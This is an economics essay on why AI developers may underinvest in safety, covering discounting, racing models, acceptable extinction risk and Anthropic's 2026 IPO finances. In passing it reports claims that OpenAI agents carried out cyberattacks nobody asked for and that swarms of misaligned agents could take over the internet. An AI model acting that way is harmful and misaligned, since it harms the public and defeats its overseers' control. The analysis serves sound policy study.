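When the harm is ten years away, the developer underspends by $5.8 billion. The unshared loss accounts for $4.6 billion of this and the discount gap for $1.2 billion. Making the developer as patient as society would raise its spending only from $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion. Even a developer that did not discount at all would spend just $2.3 billion.

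The dollar amounts understate the difference, because the last few billion dollars spent reduce risk by a large proportion. The discount gap alone leaves 3.3 times as much risk as society would choose, and the unshared loss alone leaves 100 times as much.

If the harm is three years away, the discount gap accounts for only $360 million, while the unshared loss accounts for $4.6 billion, which does not depend on when the harm occurs. The two causes have equal effects only when the harm is about 38 years away. At that distance, a developer with only one of these faults would spend $1.5 billion, compared with society's $6.1 billion. A developer with both faults would spend nothing on a harm more than about 16 years away.

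The ranking depends on the harm being much larger than the company's value, and a share of 1 percent may be too low for the biggest developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. If a $10 trillion catastrophe wiped out that value, the company's owners would bear 17.5 percent of the loss. The unshared part would then account for $1.7 billion of the shortfall, slightly more than the discount gap, and the two would be equal at about 15 years. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, the owners' share falls to under 2 percent and the original ranking holds again.

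### Why rivalry looks like impatience

Rivalry can make a patient company behave as if it were impatient, just as the risk of dismissal can for a manager. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and discounts at 7 percent. If the profits lasted for ever, they would be worth $143 billion today. Now add a hazard rate h of 20 percent a year that a rival overtakes the developer and takes its business. The value of a yearly profit π becomes

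π/(r + h)

or 10/(0.07 + 0.20), which is $37 billion, as if shareholders demanded 27 percent a year instead of 7.

This affects safety because much of what a developer stands to lose in a catastrophe is its own future business. A company that expects a rival to have taken that business by then has less to protect. (Damages are different, since victims can still sue a company that has fallen behind for what its old models did.)

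Unlike an interest rate, the hazard also depends on the developer's own choices. Six months of testing before release gives a rival six months to catch up. If each dollar spent on safety work also costs the developer a dollar in expected lost business, the full cost is two dollars, and under the spending rule the developer buys $690 million less safety work. In general, if the full cost is m times the direct cost, spending falls by ln(m)/k. Most of that second dollar is not a loss to society, because the business goes to a rival.

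The two causes call for different remedies. Cheaper capital lowers r but not h, whereas a rule that slows every developer equally can lower h without changing the return shareholders demand. People inside the industry complain mostly about h. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once.

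### A model of racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether patient companies would slow down together without being told to. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from a standstill up to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace g, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and the risk at any moment may rise as that gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only loss the firms count.

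A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, they go at full speed for ever. If they pace, the leader eventually holds back so that its rival can catch up, and from then on both advance only as fast as safety research does. (The leader may race on regardless if capability is already too far ahead of safety.)

Fudenberg and Koh ask which of these patterns is stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. The answer depends on what they call the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to start racing from the safety threshold:

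- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so either pattern could last. The leader is slightly ahead and considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing is worth 0.3396 for each unit of the leader's current profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races and gains about 1.5 percent. If the rival would instead join the slowdown once it had caught up, slowing would be worth about 0.370 by the same formulas. The firms are equally patient in both cases, which differ only in what the leader expects its rival to do.

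In this model, a lower discount rate still makes pacing easier to sustain, because the worst dangers of a race come late and patient firms give them more weight. The effect disappears if the hazard is the same however far capability is ahead of safety, because the boundaries and the effective hazard then do not depend on the discount rate.

Where the hazard does rise, the discount rate can have a large effect. The example uses r = 3, measured in the model's own units of time, not as a yearly percentage. Recalculating with r = 1.5 and everything else unchanged gives an effective hazard of about 1.26, at which racing is no longer stable. With r = 7, the effective hazard is about 0.47 and lasting pacing becomes impossible. So a model built to study rivalry gives some support to the discounting view. A high discount rate can do more damage among rivals than in the spending rule, where one developer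 decides alone.

### When a worse disaster deters nobody

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more careful because a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that slowing down does not reduce the danger and gets the opposite result. His players are two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work, or AGI), and if one holds back, the other goes ahead.

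Call the prize V, the cost of deployment I and the chance that the system is safe π, which from here on no longer stands for profit. If the system is unsafe, each player loses D. The runner-up gets a share S of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Tan derives three values of the prize from these payoffs. The numbers below assume for illustration that deployment costs $100 billion, that the system is 90 percent likely to be safe and that the runner-up gets nothing.

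| A player deploys, or should deploy, when the prize exceeds | Formula | Disaster costs each player $10 trillion | Disaster costs each player $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value at which going first beats going second | I/[(1 − 2S)π] | $0.11 trillion | $0.11 trillion |
| The value at which the leader expects to gain overall | [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π] | $1.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion |
| The value at which the two players together expect to gain | [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π | $2.3 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

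If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a player facing a $500 billion prize deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". This region widens as the disaster gets worse, because the first threshold does not move. He stresses that this holds whatever the players' discount rates, so making them more patient would not change this result.

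The cancellation depends, though, on the strong assumption that a player that waits expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system at once. If waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, the disaster term no longer cancels. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes players who have not yet started racing, while he describes a race already under way.

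Tan's winner-takes-all prize also fits a contest for military supremacy better than today's market, in which several developers sell competing models. In the example with a $10 trillion disaster, guaranteeing the runner-up about 48 percent of the prize would be enough to make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined. The result is probably more useful as a warning about the last stage of a race between governments than as an explanation of how companies choose this year's safety budget.

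### More rivals, or more cautious ones

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race to AGI in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety (summarised in UChicago Harris, 2026). As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed and the chance of catastrophe rises, whereas economists usually expect customers to benefit from more competition. Firms may keep racing even after the expected value of AGI has turned negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Fudenberg and Koh class this as a static model, in which each firm decides only once, so the result does not require impatience.

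In this model, competition improves safety only if a competitor can convince the others that it will be careful. If one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could have the same effect. In a market with few firms, giving each of them more resources may also make the race safer, because they can then spend on both safety and speed. A cap on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could make the race less safe in such a market.

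This view also implies that a company asking for regulation binding the whole industry may only want relief from the pressure to keep up, so its request is weak evidence that it puts the public first.

### Developers would die too

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill AI executives and their families, and their shareholders would lose everything. Developers might therefore seem to bear the whole loss already, so that λ is 1 and only impatience or error could lead them to do too little safety work.

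The trouble with this argument is that someone who loses everything they have still bears only part of the total loss. In Tan's model, each player suffers the full disaster but counts only its own loss, D, although the two together would lose 2D. Even a player with no rival to fear would deploy at a prize of $1.2 trillion, about half the $2.3 trillion at which the two together would expect to gain. The share of the loss that a player counts falls as more people are exposed. A company of 5,000 people that counted only their own lives, and valued them the same as anyone else's, would count 5,000 lives out of roughly 8 billion, or less than a millionth of the loss.

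The objection has some force. In the spending rule, a developer responds to λL, its own stake in dollars, and the prospect of dying could raise that stake far above the value of a company. People who would give up almost anything to survive might be very careful if only their company could cause the disaster. But when several companies could cause it, one company's caution does less to keep its own staff alive, and the company still loses as much business by being careful.

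### Disagreement about the size of the risk

A mistaken belief about the risk can lower spending more than impatience does. In the example with the harm ten years away, a developer that is as patient as society and expects to bear the whole loss would spend $6.7 billion if it correctly put the chance of harm at 10 percent. If it put the chance at 1 percent, it would spend $4.4 billion. That $2.3 billion shortfall is almost twice the one caused by the discount gap. Underestimating the risk by a factor of 3.3 reduces spending as much as discounting at 15 percent instead of 2 percent.

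Cheap capital and heavier damages would do little about this, because a company that expects no harm does not expect to pay damages, but better evidence might help. The public record does not suggest that the heads of the leading companies dismiss the danger. Tan quotes a 2023 statement, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. However, the statement gives no probability, and they risked little by signing it.

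Beliefs about rivals can matter even more than beliefs about the technology. A developer that considers itself safer than its competitors has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

D × (π_self − π_rival)

In the example with a $10 trillion disaster, suppose a player thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 89 percent. The premium is then $100 billion, which covers the entire cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A worse disaster makes the premium bigger, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race. Tan thinks the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned roughly like this. Each of them could believe that the others' systems are less safe than their own, though they cannot all be right.

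### How soon the harm might come

Recent estimates of when dangerous capabilities will arrive suggest that the delay T is short. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worried in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that some people working on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, the Los Angeles Times reported.

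These estimates concern different events, and an automated researcher is not itself a harm. They also come from people in the industry, who see more than outsiders do but may have commercial or personal reasons to expect dramatic progress. Still, they all imply delays between six months and a few years. With a one-year delay, the discount gap in the earlier example accounts for $120 million of the shortfall, and the unshared loss accounts for $4.6 billion.

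The most detailed outside check on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

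METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR's wider range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this.

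Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so rivalry limited what the public could learn about the risk. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

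The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argued that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, less than a year away. He also listed reasons it might not happen, including mistaken estimates and bottlenecks yet to appear. METR's finding covers only one company's speed on one kind of task, and it does not establish when full recursive self-improvement would occur.

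A rough doubling is enough to compare the two gaps. If a harm that once looked ten years away is now five years away, the discount gap's part of the shortfall halves to $600 million, while the unshared loss accounts for as much as before. A selfish developer would also spend more than before, because the harm it would suffer is nearer.

### Amodei's case for coordinated pacing

Amodei used to think that a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In the September essay he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly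 reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems safe.

Under the spending rule, the benefit of such a delay comes almost entirely from that last condition. At a 2 percent discount rate, a 10 percent chance of losing $10 trillion in ten years has a present value of $820 billion. Postponing the harm by two years lowers the present value only to $788 billion. If safety research also halved the risk in the meantime, the present value would fall to $394 billion.

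Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second needs coordination across the industry, which Amodei said would be legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him proposing that companies set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

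The plan fits the rivalry explanation well. Amodei said that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that a coordinated slowdown would let developers spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage. If only impatience kept a developer from slowing down, it would not need its rivals to agree. But a chief executive's account of why his company cannot slow down alone is not neutral evidence, because it blames competitors.

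In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was likely to lead to bad outcomes but objected to the person proposing to manage it. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position may gain from rules that keep every competitor where it is. Karpf did not think the industry should police itself.

METR's report added to the suspicion because it showed Anthropic's progress speeding up while its chief executive called for restraint. But most of the acceleration METR measured came before the essay, so the report cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. The rivalry models would also predict that a company might speed up while asking for a joint slowdown, though outsiders could not tell such a company from an insincere one.

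In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also answered the charge that Anthropic races to save the world from its competitors. He described a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible, and job candidates and customers then push other companies to copy them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, something similar can happen if the company's commitment is credible. Amodei conceded that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

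Outside evaluators could make such commitments easier to believe. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to the case where rivals see a firm's progress only after it releases a product. A firm can then build a lead in secret before anyone responds, and at intermediate levels of danger, pacing breaks down if the delay before rivals find out is too long. METR found several unreleased models at Anthropic, trained between July and October. Evaluators who could report on such models would shorten the delay and so reduce the gain from breaking an agreement to go slowly.

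## The view that delay has its own cost in lives

An agreement to go slowly also makes the public wait longer for whatever good the technology would do, and the spending rule leaves out this delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cut that number by half or more. If it halved the number, each year of delay would mean about 31 million deaths that could have been prevented.

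Wanting those cures soon does not mean neglecting future harm, because a patient who dies in 2034 gets nothing from a cure in 2035, whatever discount rate anyone applies. The argument applies only to safety work that delays a release. A developer can hire more safety researchers without postponing anything, and no patient loses a cure as a result. For safety work that does cause delay, the best amount for society is lower than the spending rule implies.

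### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considers how much danger would be worth accepting for a richer world. He imagines a planner who acts for everyone and decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everybody. Jones admits that he made up the risk figures. He chose 10 percent growth, five times the American average over the past 150 years, to be generous about AI's benefits.

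The planner keeps the AI running as long as

h·v(c) ≤ g

Here h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. At the start, another year of AI therefore brings a 1 percent chance of extinction, an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption, and a 10 percent gain from growth. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger are assumed to arrive at the same time, so the discount rate reduces the gain and the loss equally and doesn't affect the comparison.

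As people get richer, v rises, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner stops when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, which economists call risk aversion in this setting and which also sets the wealth effect in the Ramsey rule.

When η is 1 (log utility), v rises by one each time consumption multiplies by 2.7, and it reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. When η is 2, v rises much faster and reaches 10 once people are 57 percent richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 percent. When η is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

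The results differ so much because a value of η above 1 limits how well off money can make anyone. They are also sensitive to the level of extinction risk. At 2 percent a year, the first year would bring a loss worth 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent, so the planner would never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

### What longer lives change

Jones then turns to a single gamble. Adopting the AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth permanently from 2 to 10 percent. Welfare per person, measured in years of today's consumption, is

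W = [v + 1/(η − 1)]/R − [1/(η − 1)]/[R + (η − 1)g]

where v is now fixed at today's value of six. R is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. He sets the first two at 1 percent together and the death rate at another 1 percent, so R is 2 percent. With η at 2, W is 325 without AI and 342 with it. The planner breaks even when the chance of losing everything is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent.

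If the AI also halves the death rate, R falls to 1.5 percent, W with AI increases to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

| Risk aversion η | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

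The row for η = 1.25 applies the formula to the value Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, and the other rows are from Jones. An analyst who took η from the official discount-rate review would therefore accept several times as much risk for growth as one who chose 2 or 3.

The ceiling on welfare limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. Cutting R from 2 to 1.5 percent makes a long stream of future life worth a third more, which justifies accepting up to a 25 percent chance of losing it. The last column therefore never falls much below 25 percent, however risk-averse the planner is.

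If AI brought only wealth, a planner who gives future generations full weight would refuse any such gamble. As R approaches zero, the acceptable risk does too, because an endless future is at stake and money can improve it only so much. But the planner may accept a substantial risk if AI also lengthens lives, since future generations would live longer too. In Jones's simplest example, the same number of people are born every year and there is no discounting. If lifespans double, twice as many people are alive at any time and total welfare doubles, so the planner breaks even at a 50 percent risk of extinction.

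This result depends on the birth rate staying fixed. If families responded by having half as many children, the population would stay the same size, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would gain nothing in the long run from the longer lives. A more extreme figure in the paper, an acceptable risk of 91 percent at a very low discount rate, depends on the same assumption. With a fixed birth rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner puts enormous weight on that growth.

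### A model that allows almost no risk

Two other economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), reach a far more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses the industry's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In their baseline, η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. Their planner develops the technology only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. With log utility and the same growth and discount rates, the limit is 45 percent.

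The difference from Jones, whose formula gives 16 percent for the same η, growth rates and discount rate, comes from how much people already have to lose, not from risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero when someone has barely enough to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. For an American who spends $40,000 a year, bare survival would cost 85 cents a year.

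People who start so far above subsistence already have 99.5 percent of the welfare that money could give them, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with $250,000 in Jones's model. If survival cost a more believable $2,500 a year, then under the same equations a year of life would be worth six years of consumption and the acceptable risk would be 16 percent.

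The baseline also leaves out the possibility that AI could lengthen lives. Growiec and Prettner consider whether AI might protect humanity from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, but argue that those extinction risks are tiny compared with the danger from AI itself. That argument does not cover ordinary deaths, which are common. If one percentage point of their 3 percent discount rate reflected mortality, and AI halved that mortality, their planner would accept an extinction risk of about 17 percent. Using the lower value of life as well would raise the figure to 30 percent. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore a weak guide to policy, although what people pay to avoid small dangers at work or on the road may also be a poor guide to how bad extinction would be.

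Their model also covers a danger that the single gamble leaves out, an AI that behaves well at first and destroys humanity later. If extinction were certain to follow at a known date, the baseline planner would go ahead only if it were at least 196 years away. The planner would require 613 years with a discount rate of 1 percent, but only 118 with a rate of 5 percent. Here impatience leads to recklessness, much as Greenfield and Partnoy fear. When the danger is immediate, patience doesn't reliably make the planner more cautious. With log utility, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 69 percent, because a patient planner cares more about future wealth.

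Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay if nobody could stop AI development. With log utility, removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year for ever. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth consumption would recover its old level in about seven years. (A later model by Jones also deals with spending.)

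According to Growiec and Prettner, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have said in interviews that the chance of such a catastrophe is roughly 10 to 25 percent. In the table above, a planner with η of 2 or more would refuse a 10 percent risk even in exchange for infinite wealth, but would accept 25 percent if AI also halved the death rate. So at the risks these executives mention, the case for going ahead depends mainly on medical gains, and it fails if AI makes people rich without making them live much longer.

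### Whether descendants make up for deaths

Jones's planner considers the death of a tenth of humanity as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the second worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show how the two can differ.

In their model, a person has a chance m of dying each year and humanity has a chance M of dying out. People who care only about themselves multiply next year's welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M), since either event would stop them from enjoying it. In a population of constant size, the head of a family who values descendants' welfare as much as their own multiplies it by only (1 − M), because each death in the family is matched by a birth, so somebody will be there to enjoy what the family has saved. If m is 1 percent and M is 0.1 percent, the selfish discount rate is about 1.1 percent and the family's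 is 0.1 percent.

If evolution has shaped people to care about copies of their genes, births offset only part of the risk of dying, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. But no number of children protects a family against extinction, so M belongs in the discount rate in every version.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that people who come to think extinction more likely should discount the future more, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. How far this holds depends on the kind of prevention. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect another thousand years, and if it is 1 percent, a hundred. Cutting this year's risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds one expected year in the first case and about five weeks in the second, but permanently lowering the annual risk from 1 to 0.1 percent adds 900 years. Growiec and Prettner make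 an exception for interventions that people believe would reduce the risk, which may be the more important case for AI safety.

How they treat individual death matters more to the case for haste. If each death is a loss that no birth can repair, the benefit in the last column of the table remains, but if births make up for deaths, most of it disappears, because curing disease then adds little from the standpoint of a family or a species.

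### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom has worked on both sides of this divide. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. As he now summarises it, even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower the risk of extinction. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of flourishing, and no one has proposed delaying AI for nearly that long.

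The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, Bostrom reckons they would have 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success added just 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and objects to the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play that game are safe.

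These limits compare launching now with never launching. Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait:

t* = (1/s)·ln[P·(d + δ + s)/(d − d₁)]

P is the risk from launching today, and s is the rate at which research reduces that risk. The annual death rate is d (2.5 percent) before the launch and d₁ (about 0.07 percent) after a successful one. As before, δ is pure time preference. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now.

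If the risk of a failed launch starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months when δ is zero. A year of research would lower the risk by two percentage points. In that year 2.5 percent of people would die, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting would lose about 2 percent of people who would otherwise have lived, roughly offsetting the gain. If research cut the risk by a quarter each year, waiting more than three years would be worthwhile. If it cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, an immediate launch would be better.

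A discount rate (δ) of 3 percent lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because impatient people care less about the centuries they might gain and relatively more about surviving the next decade. The effect reverses if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, people with no time preference would wait about six months, while those with a 3 percent rate would launch at once. An outsider who knows only that a developer discounts heavily therefore cannot tell whether the developer should want an early launch.

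Counting future generations changes the answer far more than discounting does. Births then make up for individual deaths, so d becomes the yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause. If that chance is 0.1 percent and would be close to zero after a successful launch, the best wait is 29 years. Over that time, the risk would fall from the same 20 percent to under 1 percent.

Bostrom does not claim that only living people matter. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with his warning that he left out the wider analysis to keep the paper short, and that other important factors affect the best date. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only living people is the correct stance.

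Bostrom advises moving quickly to AI that matches human abilities, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system. This is almost the reverse of Amodei's proposal to gain time before models reach critical capabilities. The pause would also come just when the prize is within reach, which is when restraint is least likely in Tan's model of racing states. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, but he puts current leads at a few months. He worries that a government moratorium could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

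The argument also weakens if medicine can advance without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if ordinary research were going to slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might make sense, because most people now alive could expect to live until then. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if advanced AI is still decades away.

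### Who would choose an earlier date

People with fewer years left have more to lose by waiting. The table applies the formula to three groups, assuming that the risk falls by a tenth each year and that people have no time preference.

| Years a person can expect to live without AI | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 8 months | 9 years |
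| 60 | 4 years | 13 years |

Old and young people disagree about the date by about four years at the lower risk and by more than twelve at the higher one, so the public may become more divided if it comes to see AI as more dangerous.

Self-interest alone does not determine what people want. Grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want cures for their parents. Poll answers about the pace of AI also reflect how dangerous people believe it is. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, would gain more from an early success than most younger people. But he reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

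Wealthier people would accept less extinction risk for the same growth because they place a higher value on life. Under Jones's first rule with η at 2, an American with average consumption would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth. Someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4 percent, and someone with twice as much would accept up to 0.8 percent. These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, so a poor person who expected the gains to go to others would have little reason to accept the risk.

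Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore choose an earlier launch date. It might choose a later one if it thought that a life of about 70 years was already complete, because the young would then have most to lose from a failed launch. He rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem worth little today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness.

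By the same reasoning, the founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, since they are rich and most are far from old age. But Bostrom notes that some people may want an early launch for glory, profit or influence. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more, because they will die within decades anyway, whereas humanity need not. Growiec and Prettner fear that the choice will fall to a few political leaders or chief executives who seem exceptionally willing to run existential risks, and that their preferences will override everyone else's.

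Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, without necessarily endorsing it (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). The paper's argument about lives is a weaker defence of racing when a developer has rivals. If one developer stops for six months of testing and a competitor delivers the same cures three months later than the developer would have, patients wait three months longer, while the developer may lose its whole market. Concern for patients is therefore a reason to worry about a pause that binds every company, but it gives a single developer much less reason to skip its own tests.

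## How capital, pay and control set the horizon of AI developers

A developer that wants three more months of testing needs cash to pay its bills, staff who will accept the delay and managers who can keep their jobs through it. Outsiders mostly had to guess about these things until October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Trading began on 19 November. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. Together with a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the deal raised more than $107 billion, a record.

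### Small cash losses, very large commitments

Anthropic's reported losses make its investors look very patient. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that the company lost more than $50 billion in the two years to the end of 2025. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* puts the loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion.

Most of that money never left the company. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, loans that later turn into shares. As its valuation rose, those future shares became more valuable, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. Such charges make up $72.4 billion of the first-half figure. Based on numbers Mowshowitz quotes in a close reading of the prospectus, they also make up about $41 billion of the roughly $52 billion lost before 2026. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised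 $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so in five years it had spent only $9.4 billion more than it earned.

Anthropic's underlying business was close to breaking even. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the third. Lenders do not price the company's debt like a start-up's either. Mowshowitz reports a credit rating one notch below investment grade and a yield of about 8.5 percent on its junior debt. That yield includes inflation and some compensation for the risk of default. Shareholders will want a higher return than lenders do, but a venture capitalist's 50 percent discount rate suits a company at an earlier stage than Anthropic in late 2026.

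Anthropic's spending commitments show its long horizon more clearly. As of 30 September it had committed about $895.4 billion under purchase agreements and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes perhaps another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

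Press reports give several smaller totals. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* covers six partners in a September draft of the prospectus, and about 80 percent of that sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. Muppidi and Hirsch report a New York Times tally of $807 billion, which adds up the contracts listed in the October filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel. Anthropic did not publish its own total until 2 November, when it filled in a table it had previously left blank.

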